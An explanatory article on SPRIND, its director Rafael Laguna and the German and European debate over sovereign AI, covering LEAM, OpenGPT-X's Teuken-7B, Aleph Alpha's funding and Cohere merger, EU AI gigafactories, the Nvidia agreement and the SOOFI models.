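# SPRIND and the German and European debate on sovereign AI and large language models

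## SPRIND, Rafael Laguna and the argument about dependence on US firms

SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen), is a state-owned company in Leipzig. It looks for inventions that could open up new markets or industries and pays for the early years of their development, when private investors often stay away. Its founding director, Rafael Laguna de la Vera, is a software entrepreneur with a background in open source, meaning software whose code anyone can read, change and reuse.

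SPRIND and its director, Rafael Laguna, are part of a debate about how far Europe can safely rely on American companies for artificial intelligence (AI). US firms build most of the leading AI models, design most of the chips that run them and operate much of the cloud computing that European companies and ministries rent. Some in the debate want Europe to build its own equivalents. Others would settle for being able to change supplier, and a third group would rather put the money into whatever technology comes next.

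### A state company with unusual freedom

The federal government decided on 29 August 2018 to set up SPRIND. According to Fraunhofer ISI's *Evaluation of the technical supervision of the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovations*, the government wanted to close a gap in the funding for finding, testing and developing research ideas with breakthrough potential. Laguna was appointed in July 2019. 1E9's *Rafael Laguna de la Vera, Director, SPRIND* reports that early plans gave the agency ten years and about €1 billion.

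SPRIND entered the commercial register on 16 December 2019. Its *Corporate Governance Bericht 2024* (2025) lists the Federal Republic as sole shareholder, Laguna as scientific managing director and Berit Dannenberg as commercial managing director. The May version of SPRIND's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the same two as the management board. Under them, Carsten Dirks has overseen AI, digital sovereignty, robotics and aviation since January 2026. Informa Connect's *Carsten Dirks* lists his earlier posts as chief operating officer at Open-Xchange, the company Laguna used to run, and at Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that built language models. These career links do not show that SPRIND had any part in Aleph Alpha.

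At first SPRIND could fund an idea in three ways. It could give a team a research contract to check whether the idea holds up, found a wholly owned subsidiary to carry the research forward, or run a "Challenge", a competition in which several publicly funded teams work on one problem and some drop out after each round. Under the SPRIND Freedom Act (SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz), which appeared in the federal gazette on 29 December 2023, SPRIND may also award grants in its own name, lend money and buy shares. It took its first stakes under the new rules in 2024. According to SPRIND's 2026 funding booklet, when it invests in a start-up, new private investors must supply at least 30 percent of the round and lead the negotiations.

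The fullest public account of how the agency works is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026), the government's answer of 17 June to questions from the opposition party AfD. By the end of April 2026 SPRIND had funded 314 projects. It stopped funding 172 of them after concluding that the hoped-for breakthrough could not be achieved, roughly as expected for an agency instructed to take risks. The government reports an investment volume of €259 million at the end of 2024 and €401 million at the end of 2025. The research ministry supervises the agency only lightly and sets it no performance targets.

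According to the government's answer, SPRIND picks projects by nine criteria, including disruptive potential, economic effect, technical risk and the quality of the team. Reducing dependence on foreign suppliers is not one of them. When the AfD asked for calculations of the economic benefit, including any reduction of dependencies, the government supplied none. It replied that research on innovation left no doubt about the approach and that new contracts would let SPRIND survey its companies more regularly.

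SPRIND is a general innovation agency with an interest in digital independence, but most of its money goes to other fields. Energy and medicine together account for half of all funding commitments, IT hardware for 5.8 percent and IT software for 4.3 percent. The agency's competitions are counted separately. One of them, Next Frontier AI, was launched in December 2025 to help build at least three European frontier AI labs, which are companies that train their own models at or near the best level in the world and sell products built on them. Its opening round accounted for 0.12 percent in April 2026.

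### What sovereignty means, and what a language model is made of

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, its firms and its citizens to choose, control and replace the digital technology they depend on. Politicians used the phrase for years without agreeing on what it meant. On 17 June 2026 the French and German governments tried to settle its meaning in a joint paper, which Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) published in full in *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). They define it as being able to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control" digital technology, including hardware, independently and securely, so that a state, an administration or a company has the final say over its own affairs.

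The two governments then break this down into six dimensions:

- the power to enforce one's own laws and conditions against suppliers
- the skills to design, deploy and use the technology
- economic value creation inside the EU
- protection of data, including from the reach of foreign law
- the possibility of replacing one system with another in reasonable time and at reasonable cost
- resilient infrastructure, including computing centres for AI

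A strength in one dimension can make up for a weakness in another, and the requirements rise with the risk. A ministry might accept a foreign supplier for drafting press releases but refuse it for tax files. The paper favours providers with headquarters in the EU but allows "trusted international partner" states under certain conditions. It describes such partners by their conduct on human rights, the rule of law and data protection, which leaves whether the United States qualifies very much open to dispute. The paper is not legally binding, excludes defence and commits no government to any spending.

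Dependence is harder to assess in AI because a model has several layers, and a user can depend on others for some layers but not the rest. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, a large, generally trained model that others adapt to particular uses. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

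Many companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. The customer's questions then travel to the supplier's servers, and the supplier sets the price, can change the model at any time and can cut the customer off. An open-weight model removes much of this dependence because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, though the training data and code may stay secret. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study, change and rebuild it.

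The analogy with ordinary open-source software is weaker here, because rebuilding a large model requires the compute to train it again, even with the full recipe, while a competent programmer can rebuild most open programs from their source code on a laptop.

*Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues, 2025) examined the LLM projects that the German federal administration develops for itself. It assessed the administration's ability to switch the technology, shape it and influence its suppliers. The projects did well on switching. Most run on the state's own hardware, and offices can replace one model with another with low to moderate effort. The tools only assist staff, so a failure would not stop an office from working. But the models are mostly open ones from outside Europe, and the researchers advised the government to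 examine whether it should have an open European model of its own. Their fairly reassuring verdict covers the models and applications but not cloud infrastructure, which they did not assess.

### Laguna's case

Laguna founded his first company, Elephant Software, at sixteen, according to the European Innovation Council's *Rafael Laguna*. Before SPRIND, he ran Open-Xchange, a German company that makes open-source email and office software for internet providers. Its products compete with services from Google and Microsoft, so the business dealt with the question of who controls everyday software long before people asked the same question about AI.

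Laguna's public argument as head of SPRIND began with industrial decline. In *Welcome Inside*, SPRIND's self-portrait of 2 July 2020, he described the agency's mission as turning research and inventions into new companies or even industries that secure prosperity in Germany and Europe. He thought Germans should trade their "fear gene" for a "courage gene". *Welcome Inside* lists digitalisation, climate change and an ageing population among the challenges in which Germany and Europe must find their position, but does not mention American technology companies.

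Laguna put the diagnosis more sharply in SPRIND's *Creating the Future We Want* (2022). He argued that Germany still lives largely off the drug, chemical and car industries it founded in the second half of the nineteenth century, and that over the past 80 years or so it had "rested too much on these laurels". He pointed above all to computer hardware and software as the industries that matter today. On this account, a country that buys its software abroad can get excellent software but loses value creation, because the companies, the profits and the next generation of engineers are elsewhere.

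Some arguments against dependence come from other participants in the debate, not from Laguna. The French and German governments worry about coercion through foreign law or technical restrictions, foreign access to European data, and lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs too much to be practical. The economist Francesca Bria, who coined the term "EuroStack" for a European alternative, argues that imported technology undermines European values as well as autonomy. Running an open-weight model on a local server protects quite well against foreign data access and sudden price rises, but it does little for value creation, because the company that trained the model still has the expertise and most of the paying customers.

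Laguna's remedies follow from the industrial diagnosis. In 2020 he praised a strong state, calling "an active and (in moderation) regulatory state" a bulwark for social peace. The context was the pandemic, so this is a general view of government and not a proposal for regulating technology companies. In SPRIND's 2023/24 report, an essay by Laguna and the writer Thomas Ramge accepted that the state has to save money but insisted that it must not skimp on the future. Their essay "We can still be world champions" followed on 4 November 2025. SPRIND summarises its message as cautiously hopeful, saying that Germany's position is not so bad but that the innovation system needs a boost in at least three areas. The agency's magazine made the case for more risk capital in October 2020, calling for a closed cycle of financing from a company's birth to its stock-market listing or sale. Public procurement,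 which many sovereignty advocates favour most, is prominent in the Franco-German paper but hardly appears in these texts.

The arrival of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 changed the argument somewhat, but slowly. Twelve days later SPRIND released a podcast episode on technological sovereignty, but it was about open software, with Adriana Groh, co-founder of the Sovereign Tech Fund, as the guest. The agency had already started a competition for new computing concepts in July 2022. According to its list of press releases, a contest against digital deception reached the selection of teams in November 2024, and Composite Learning, a contest on AI training, did so in February 2025. Next Frontier AI came only on 3 December 2025, and SPRIND announced the ten selected teams on 17 July 2026.

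Over the same period, Laguna began to talk less about German prosperity and more about European resilience. On 26 January 2026, SPRIND announced the year's first podcast episode, promising a conversation with Laguna about how Europe can become technologically more resilient "and not just talk about it". ChatGPT probably does not fully explain this shift. heise online's *Digital sovereignty yes* notes that the Trump administration's harsh line had by then intensified German doubts about American suppliers in general.

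### From the open-source argument to an institution

SPRIND's clearest action on digital sovereignty concerns the freely available code libraries and standard protocols that programmers use to build most applications. Volunteers maintain many of these components in their spare time. In 2021 a vulnerability in one of them, Log4j, exposed systems worldwide, much as the Heartbleed bug had in 2014.

In SPRIND's *Strengthening Digital Sovereignty*, Groh and Fiona Krakenbürger, both formerly of the Prototype Fund, a German programme for open-source projects, describe the cause as a free-rider problem. Every company uses the component and assumes that somebody else will maintain it. Good code spreads quickly because it costs nothing, until its use far outgrows its maintainers' resources. They proposed treating such software as public infrastructure and paying for its upkeep, and developed this proposal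 in a feasibility study for the economics ministry. With others around the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, they initiated the Sovereign Tech Fund. SPRIND hosted the fund and its pilot round.

The fund began work in 2022 with money from the economics ministry, according to The Open Source Way's *Sovereign Tech Fund*. SPRIND says the fund supported more than 45 technologies with contracts worth around €18.5 million. The contracts pay for maintenance, security work and further development. The fund also tried out maintainer fellowships and a bug-finding programme. On 6 January 2025 SPRIND split the project off into a subsidiary, the Sovereign Tech Agency, headed by Groh.

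This is an unusually direct application of the open-source view for a public institution, and €18.5 million is very little money for code on which large parts of the economy run. But the fund maintains software that everyone uses, including American technology companies. A safer code library makes a German ministry less likely to suffer a breach without giving it a European supplier. The fund also supports only basic software, which excludes language models.

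SPRIND has not made openness a general rule either. According to the government's description of SPRIND's contracts, teams normally keep the patents and software rights that result from a Challenge, but the agency can demand a free, non-exclusive right to use the results. Grant recipients keep all their rights. The description includes no requirement that teams publish their code.

The Sovereign Cloud Stack is based on similar ideas. It is a set of open-source components that different providers can use to build compatible clouds, so that customers can move between them. The project does not appear in SPRIND's account of its work on digital sovereignty, so that account is no basis for crediting the agency with it.

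### EuroStack, and what a reviewer signs

The most ambitious plan linked to Laguna is much larger than anything SPRIND could finance. In February 2025, *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) proposed spending €300 billion over ten years on European digital technologies, from raw materials and chips to networks, cloud computing, software and AI. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned and published the study.

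The paper starts from the estimate that Europe imports over 80 percent of its digital infrastructure and technologies. For AI, it cites a 2023 feasibility study by LEAM, a German initiative for large AI models, which found that developers in the United States had produced 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 and those in China 15 percent. The paper proposes common standards, investment in strategic capabilities and partnerships abroad, and describes making everything in Europe as neither feasible nor desirable. Bria also calls for an "EU Sovereign Tech Fund" to scale up European chips, AI clouds and open-source systems. The name recalls the German fund, which supports the upkeep of code libraries, but the EU fund would finance industrial expansion on a much larger scale.

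The study lists Laguna and Joerg Resch, an innovation manager at SPRIND, among 19 reviewers, and Groh among the additional contributors. Reviewers comment on a draft but are not responsible for the final text. Those listed also include members of the European Parliament from the conservative, social democratic and green groups, a policy director from Mozilla and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who are unlikely to agree on how to spend €300 billion. The listing shows that Laguna and Resch were close to the discussion, but it does not make the plan or the sum SPRIND's position.

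### What open code leaves untouched

A European office can download an open model for free, but it still needs imported processors to run it, rented cloud servers when its own run out, and investors for the company that maintains the system. For many German businesses, chips are a more pressing worry than AI. In a 2025 survey by the industry association Bitkom, cited by Wachsmann and colleagues, 49 percent of companies said they were strongly dependent on imported semiconductors and 20 percent said the same of imported AI.

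Supporters of open source concede part of this. Groh (2024) argued in a statement of 2 December that governments can inspect and adapt open code without depending on individual vendors, but added that integrating and maintaining it takes technical know-how and resources. An office without skilled staff will hire a contractor and may then depend on it. In the heise interview, Oliver Grün, president of an association of medium-sized German IT companies, supports digital sovereignty but opposes restricting it to open source. The association's members would have something to lose from such a restriction, but his point could still be right.

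Michiel Leenaars of NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open technology, takes the opposite view. In 2026, netzpolitik.org asked Leenaars whether a European preference in procurement would help, and the reply, *Any dependency is a bad thing*, became the interview's title. On that view, European ownership doesn't guarantee independence, because customers who cannot control or replace a product still depend on its vendor, wherever the vendor is based. This seems right for software, but it helps less with processors, because there are few alternatives and a new factory takes years to build.

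SPRIND answers the objection mainly through what it funds. In September 2026 it opened a €40 million competition with its Dutch counterpart NADI, the agencies' first joint programme. The competition aims to use AI to cut chip development from years to weeks, according to Tech.eu's *SPRIND and NADI launch €40M challenge to reinvent European chip design* (2026). Faster design could let small European companies develop specialised chips that only the largest companies can afford to develop today. Someone would still have to manufacture the chips, and Europe makes 9 percent of the world's microchips while using about 20 percent, according to Bria and colleagues. The single factory that Intel planned in Germany and abandoned in July 2025 had a budget of €30 billion.

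SPRIND can now invest alongside private funds, but the sums are small. The government's table for 2025 lists €13 million in shares and €20.2 million in convertible loans (loans that can later turn into shares). With these amounts, SPRIND cannot buy Europe out of its dependence at any layer and can only look for technology that makes an existing layer matter less. Laguna took a similar view of climate change in his 2020 self-portrait, where he wrote that "the only way to solve the problems of progress is through more progress."

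## The first German attempts at large language models, 2022 to 2024

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three German groups were trying to give the country its own language models. An industry association was campaigning for a national AI computer, a publicly funded research consortium was working on an open model, and Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, was selling its models to companies and public offices. There is no record of SPRIND running or financing any of the three, but it commented on the association's plan in a strategy paper of November 2023.

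### LEAM, a plan for a national AI computer

Germany's AI association, the KI Bundesverband, presented its Large European AI Models (LEAM) initiative in Brussels in June 2021 (KI Bundesverband, 2021). A year earlier, the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that wrote far better than its predecessors. The association feared that a few foreign companies would control such models, much as Google controls internet search. More than 40 research and business institutions backed the initiative, and the economics ministry commissioned the association to study whether it could work.

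The KI Bundesverband's study *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023) came out on 24 January 2023. Its co-authors included the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and two law firms. In a press release that day, the KI Bundesverband (2023) warned that German companies feared serious competitive disadvantages because they lacked full access to the American and Chinese models that dominated the field.

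The association proposed a computing centre reserved for AI, with about 60 staff. Researchers, companies and start-ups would book time there to train foundation models or pay the staff to adapt an existing model to their field. The centre would also maintain a pool of training data and run finished models for customers. If the state paid for any of it, at least 80 percent of the models would have to be open source.

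The cost estimate was based on Selene, a supercomputer belonging to the American chipmaker Nvidia. The German machine would have had 4,480 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, and could have trained a model the size of GPT-3 in about seven to ten days.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Hardware | €260 million |
| Electricity | €77 million |
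| Staff | €36 million |
| Rack space and offices | €6 million |
| Total | about €380 million |

The centre could not have earned this money back. The association estimated that selling a fifth of the centre's capacity at cost, €2.25 per GPU hour, would bring in about €14 million a year, although multiplying its own price by its own number of hours gives nearly €18 million. Consulting and help with training would bring in another €5 million. Since the centre would cost €95 million a year, this would leave a gap of more than €70 million before any income from running models for customers.

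The hard part was finding someone to fill the gap. Some companies had signalled interest in a joint venture, but the association thought purely private financing unlikely, because the technology was changing fast and the sums far exceeded what most European venture funds invest. Private owners would also be tempted to put paying customers ahead of training open models. Public financing was difficult too, because rules on state aid, competition and tax usually restrict how far a publicly financed computing centre can serve private companies, for whom LEAM was mainly intended. According to the internet industry association eco, another co-author, the recommended next step was to set up a project development company to build up the infrastructure and services.

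The German government made no commitments in *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, its March 2023 reply to questions from the AfD. It called the €300 million investment named in an earlier LEAM concept plausible, but was still examining the options, including the use of computing centres that already existed or were under construction. It did not share the association's view that a lack of computing power acutely threatened Germany's digital sovereignty. The research ministry was already spending €55 million on four AI service centres, which were to give universities and companies access to AI computing until 2025.

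In August 2023 the KI Bundesverband (2023) was still asking for a dedicated computing infrastructure and funding for it. The government seems never to have formally rejected the proposal. It never published its reasons for not building the centre as proposed, but its March answer suggests that it saw less urgency than the association did and hoped the computers it was already funding would be enough.

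### SPRIND's answer to LEAM

SPRIND agreed with LEAM that Germany urgently needed to catch up in general-purpose language models in its five-page paper *Contribution to an AI Strategy for Germany* (2 November 2023). The German version, *Beitrag zu einer KI-Strategie für Deutschland* (2023), is slightly more guarded, saying that a race to catch up, of the kind LEAM was aiming for, "seems" urgently necessary.

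But SPRIND doubted that German companies could win by imitating OpenAI, Google and others, because nothing would set them apart. It argued that digital sovereignty had not been enough of a selling point either, citing the failure to establish European "hyperscalers", cloud companies on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. The agency wrote this in 2023, when sovereignty was the main argument for most German AI projects.

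SPRIND proposed four measures instead:

- competitions for AI in particular fields, such as engineering, law and medicine
- a competition to build shared pools of industrial data, which German manufacturers have and Google does not
- funding for open-source language models, on the pattern of the Sovereign Tech Fund
- more computing capacity, together with new kinds of AI hardware

The agency agreed with LEAM that Germany had too little computing power. It wanted to add AI chips to existing supercomputer centres rather than build a new one, as LEAM proposed. It also wanted to develop German hardware for niches or for efficiency gains of at least a factor of ten. It noted that adapting an open model is cheap compared with training a new one. German firms could then earn money from support and services, as SUSE and Red Hat have done with the free operating system Linux.

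The paper does not estimate what its four measures would cost. It also reads partly as a bid for work, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Each measure draws on SPRIND's own competitions, subsidiaries or hosted projects, and the agency points out that the government can commission it without a tender. The paper does not name Laguna, and no separate remark by him on LEAM has been found.

### OpenGPT-X and Teuken-7B

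OpenGPT-X did get public money, about €14 million from the economics ministry, which was less than 4 percent of what LEAM's centre would have cost. The project ran from 1 January 2022 to 31 March 2025. Two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS, led a consortium of ten partners. According to TU Dresden's *Multilingual and open source* (2024), the others were the Jülich research centre, DFKI, TU Dresden, the cloud provider IONOS, Aleph Alpha, the insurance software firm ControlExpert, the broadcaster WDR and the KI Bundesverband. Several partners had also worked on the LEAM study, so the circle of people behind the early German projects was fairly small.

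On 26 November 2024 the consortium released Teuken-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source* describes how the team trained it from scratch in all 24 official EU languages on JUWELS, a supercomputer in Jülich. About half of the training text was in languages other than English, around 40 percent was in English, and the rest was program code. By Fraunhofer's count, 8 percent of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B, a free model of similar size from the American company Meta, was in languages other than English.

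The team's most useful technical contribution was probably its tokenizer. Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that its developers derive from sample texts. Character sequences that are common in the sample become single tokens, and rarer ones are split. If most of the sample is English, an everyday English word is often one token, while a long German compound is split into several.

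With a tokenizer trained on English, an English word takes about 1.3 tokens, a German word about 1.8 and a French word about 2, according to a rule of thumb in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Ein nicht-englisches KI-Sprachmodell* (ÖAW-ITA, 2024). A German text therefore takes nearly 40 percent more tokens than an English text with the same number of words. Each token requires computation, both in training and in use, and commercial suppliers usually charge by the token. Models can also handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so less German text fits in.

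OpenGPT-X designed its tokenizer for European languages from the start, giving German, Finnish or Hungarian words more entries of their own so that they are split into fewer fragments. Fraunhofer compared how much extra computing various tokenizers need for non-English text and found that Teuken's needed the least. This lowers running costs for anyone who processes large amounts of such text, but it does not make the model more capable.

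Teuken performed respectably for a model of its size and date. Fraunhofer tested it in 21 languages on three standard sets of questions, covering school science, everyday plausibility and common misconceptions. Among the open models of similar size in the comparison, it came second on each set and had the best average. These scores call for some caution because, as ÖAW-ITA points out, many tests in other languages are machine translations of English questions. Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X* also reports that the model still had room to improve in logical thinking, coding and mathematics, which are among the abilities businesses pay for.

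The licences also limited commercial use. Companies could use the first release, version 0.4, commercially, but Fraunhofer later published a clearly better version 0.6 for non-commercial purposes only. The firms that the project was supposed to help therefore had to use the older model or negotiate for the newer one.

SPRIND is not among the partners or funders of OpenGPT-X. SPRIND's 2023 strategy paper calls for public funding of open-source language models but does not mention that the economics ministry had been paying for one for almost two years.

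### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, which Jonas Andrulis founded in 2019, was the commercial attempt, and for a while politicians and journalists treated it as Germany's answer to OpenAI. Its Luminous models had 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *HPE, SAP back $500M+ funding round for language model developer Aleph Alpha* (2023). The largest was ten times the size of Teuken. The company aimed the models at businesses and governments that wanted to keep control of their data. In its LEAM answer, the government named Luminous as an example of a European alternative but admitted that suppliers from outside Europe dominated the market.

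On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The leading investors were Bosch Ventures, the AI business park Ipai in Heilbronn and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. SAP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also invested. Aleph Alpha called the sum a "total investment" in the headline, but in the small print it mentioned money for applied research and licences that some investors had bought in advance.

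Only €110 million of it, less than a quarter, was equity, meaning money in exchange for shares. Wikipedia's *Aleph Alpha* lists the rest as €300 million in research funding for a subsidiary and €60 million in order commitments. The breakdown became public only in the summer of 2024, and Wikipedia lists critical reports in *Capital* and *Gründerszene*, both from 9 July. The research funding alone would have paid for OpenGPT-X about twenty times over. But investors who buy shares are betting on a company's profits, and they bet much less on Aleph Alpha than the announcement implied.

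Aleph Alpha had set a sales target of $6 million for 2023, but it took in less than €1 million and lost €18.9 million.

In 2024 the company stopped trying to compete with the largest general models and turned to software that helps firms and authorities use AI in their own systems. It continued its research, and Techzine reported in August 2024 that it had released open-source models designed to comply with the EU's AI Act. It later worked with the chipmaker AMD on an architecture without a tokenizer, described in heise online's *Aleph Alpha*. This was meant to make models easier to adapt to new languages and specialist vocabulary, a problem the OpenGPT-X team had tackled less radically. In October 2026 the company published another language model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

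By then Andrulis had lost his post as chief executive. A few months later, on 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha announced a plan to combine with Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells models customers can run on their own computers. The Schwarz Group committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Cohere's owners would get about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, according to a news report that Infinity Compliance reposted, citing *Handelsblatt*. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* treats the deal as an acquisition, which fits that division of shares.

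The two companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September 2026. The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*), which would make Aleph Alpha's share worth roughly $2 billion. The new company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, noted that regulators still had to approve the merger. There was no news of its completion by early December, so Aleph Alpha was apparently still a separate company, with the Schwarz Group as a major shareholder.

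Whether this is a loss for digital sovereignty depends on which aspect of sovereignty matters most. A German ministry that runs a Cohere model on its own servers keeps control of its data, and its supplier is Canadian rather than American. The outcome is worse if judged by Laguna's argument about value creation, since most of the profits would go to shareholders of a Canadian firm.

There is no known statement by Laguna or SPRIND about Aleph Alpha, and no known support from either for the company. SPRIND was not among the investors named in 2023, and could hardly have been, because the law that allowed it to buy shares in companies appeared only at the end of that December. The one known link is Carsten Dirks, who worked at Aleph Alpha before joining SPRIND.

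### Money, compute and customers

In 2022 private investors put $47.3 billion into AI in the United States and $2.3 billion in Germany, according to Stanford University figures quoted in a Bundestag document. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, according to SPRIND's strategy paper, which was more than 20 times the four-year budget for LEAM. Nobody in Germany had enough money to match the leading American models, and the OpenGPT-X consortium did not seriously try to.

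Getting access to computing power was as much a problem as the amount available. German supercomputers mostly served science, and researchers had to apply for time on them. In May 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS and its partner AI Sweden won 8.8 million GPU hours on a new machine in Barcelona, as announced in Fraunhofer IAIS's *8,8 Millionen GPU-Stunden für große Sprachmodelle* (2024). It was one of the largest allocations of its kind. At full load, LEAM's computer would have supplied as many hours in about twelve weeks, though the chips are not strictly comparable. But a national computer would have aged quickly. The LEAM estimate used Nvidia's A100 chip and spread the cost over four years, and the study noted that a more powerful successor would replace the A100 in 2023. Either way, the chips would probably have come from an American company.

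Demand is harder to judge. In a 2024 Bitkom survey, which Fraunhofer IIS (2026) cites in favour of German models, 84 percent of companies using or planning to use generative AI said that the supplier's home country was very or fairly important to them. Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue suggests that few of them were ready to pay extra for it. Cohere, which makes a similar offer, had reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue by 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. The comparison is a little unfair to Aleph Alpha, because Cohere's figure comes from three years later and a worldwide market. Still, it shows that there are customers for models they can run themselves, so it is hard to blame Aleph Alpha's results on a lack of demand alone.

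Free models from abroad also weakened the case for a German one. In the LEAM survey, 58 percent of AI companies had named the shortage of open-source foundation models as an obstacle. By the time Teuken came out, German firms could download Llama or a model from the French company Mistral for free, and Teuken's remaining advantages were its European languages and known origin. Fraunhofer IIS has since developed a smaller German model with 2.7 billion parameters, whose prototype runs on a smartphone chip. Others, including the later project SOOFI, returned to the idea of a large, publicly funded open model.

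## Public plans for open models and computing centres, 2025 to 2026

LEAM's 2023 plan called for a national computing centre and open models to be trained there. From 2025 governments pursued both, but as separate projects. The EU wants seven huge computing centres for about €30 billion, while Germany has put €20 million into open language models. Researchers and entrepreneurs still disagree about whether Europe needs its own large models.

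### The gigafactories

"AI gigafactory" is the EU's name for a very large, partly publicly funded computing centre built to train and run the largest AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the idea in Paris in February 2025, with a €20 billion fund for four sites. A non-binding first round drew 76 proposals by June 2025. Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group and the cloud provider IONOS were among the German companies that showed interest.

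The formal competition for AI gigafactories, now planned for seven sites, opened on 30 July 2026. The EU is offering €10 billion and hopes private investors will add €20 billion, as McNeil reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. Together the seven would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI centres.

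Most of this money has not yet been committed. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened, and that the chips would still be American.

The budget looks tight even if the rest of the money arrives. Seven sites need 700,000 chips, which leaves about €43,000 per chip for the processor, building, cooling and power supply. Schindera reports in *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe* that Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia put the cost of their new Munich centre at €1 billion for up to 10,000 chips. That is roughly €100,000 per chip, and at the same rate the gigafactories would cost €70 billion. Large orders bring discounts, and the two budgets may not cover the same things. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that some sites will be smaller or open later than planned.

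Private investors are supposed to pay two thirds of the cost, and they will want to know who will rent the chips. LEAM had the same problem on a much smaller scale. McNeil quotes a Commission report of June 2026 that predicts European companies and authorities will continue to rely on American AI providers, because European ones are struggling to keep up. If so, few European developers will need 100,000 chips at once. Operators would also pay two or three times as much for electricity as their competitors in the United States and China.

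The EU has kept its ambitions despite this. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion and at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). Later that month the Commission received a "blueprint" for closing the AI gap with the United States and China, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026).

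### The agreement with Nvidia

The Industrial AI Cloud, a computing centre in Munich, went into service in February 2026, before Germany had a gigafactory. Deutsche Telekom operates it, and Schindera expected it to raise the country's AI computing power by about 50 percent. On 19 October the federal government and Nvidia signed a declaration of intent at an investment summit in Berlin.

According to Hintze's *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung*, the declaration has two aims: AI models for industry, building on the German project SOOFI, and "physical AI", meaning AI for robots, self-driving vehicles and factories. Nvidia is to contribute chips, software and engineers. Press reports mentioned a sum in the hundreds of millions of euros, but the government gave no figures. It is also unclear who will own the models and what each side has committed to deliver.

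The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, had asked researchers about the plan before the announcement. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), they considered the cooperation sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology thought it unrealistic to do without Nvidia at present. He liked that companies should be able to adapt the models, run them themselves and keep control of their data.

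Björn Ommer of LMU Munich called the agreement a necessary bridge but not a final destination. In his view, a country that shuts itself off from the best available chips loses the chance to develop its own AI systems. He considers control over a computing centre's operation, data and use more important for now than where its chips come from. Both want Europe to build up other hardware suppliers at the same time.

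That second task may get harder as the first succeeds. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, need extra work to run on other manufacturers' chips, so every German project that builds on CUDA makes switching later more difficult. Under the Franco-German definition of sovereignty, the agreement helps with skills and infrastructure but probably makes the technology harder to replace.

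### What SOOFI has delivered

SOOFI, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models, is the closest thing Germany has to a successor to OpenGPT-X. Six research institutions and two start-ups, ellamind and Merantix Momentum, are developing the models. The KI Bundesverband, the association behind LEAM, coordinates the work, and the economics ministry pays for it. The project set out to build a model with about 100 billion parameters.

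Its first result, Soofi S, is smaller, with about 30 billion parameters, and works mainly in German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. Training ran in Munich from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia chips, covered about 27 trillion tokens and took roughly 253,000 chip-hours. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could in principle supply that many chip-hours in under three hours, so a project of this size hardly needs one.

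Soofi S is designed to keep running costs low. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many parts, called experts, that specialise during training. For each token, a small component called a router picks 6 of the 128 experts in a layer, so the model uses only about 3.2 billion parameters per token.

Soofi S also processes long texts more efficiently. A standard language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and rereads them each time it produces a new one, so it slows down as the text grows. In Soofi S, most of the layers that do this job instead keep a running summary of fixed size. With long inputs and many requests at once, Soofi S produced eight to nine times as much text per chip as conventional models with 14 to 27 billion parameters.

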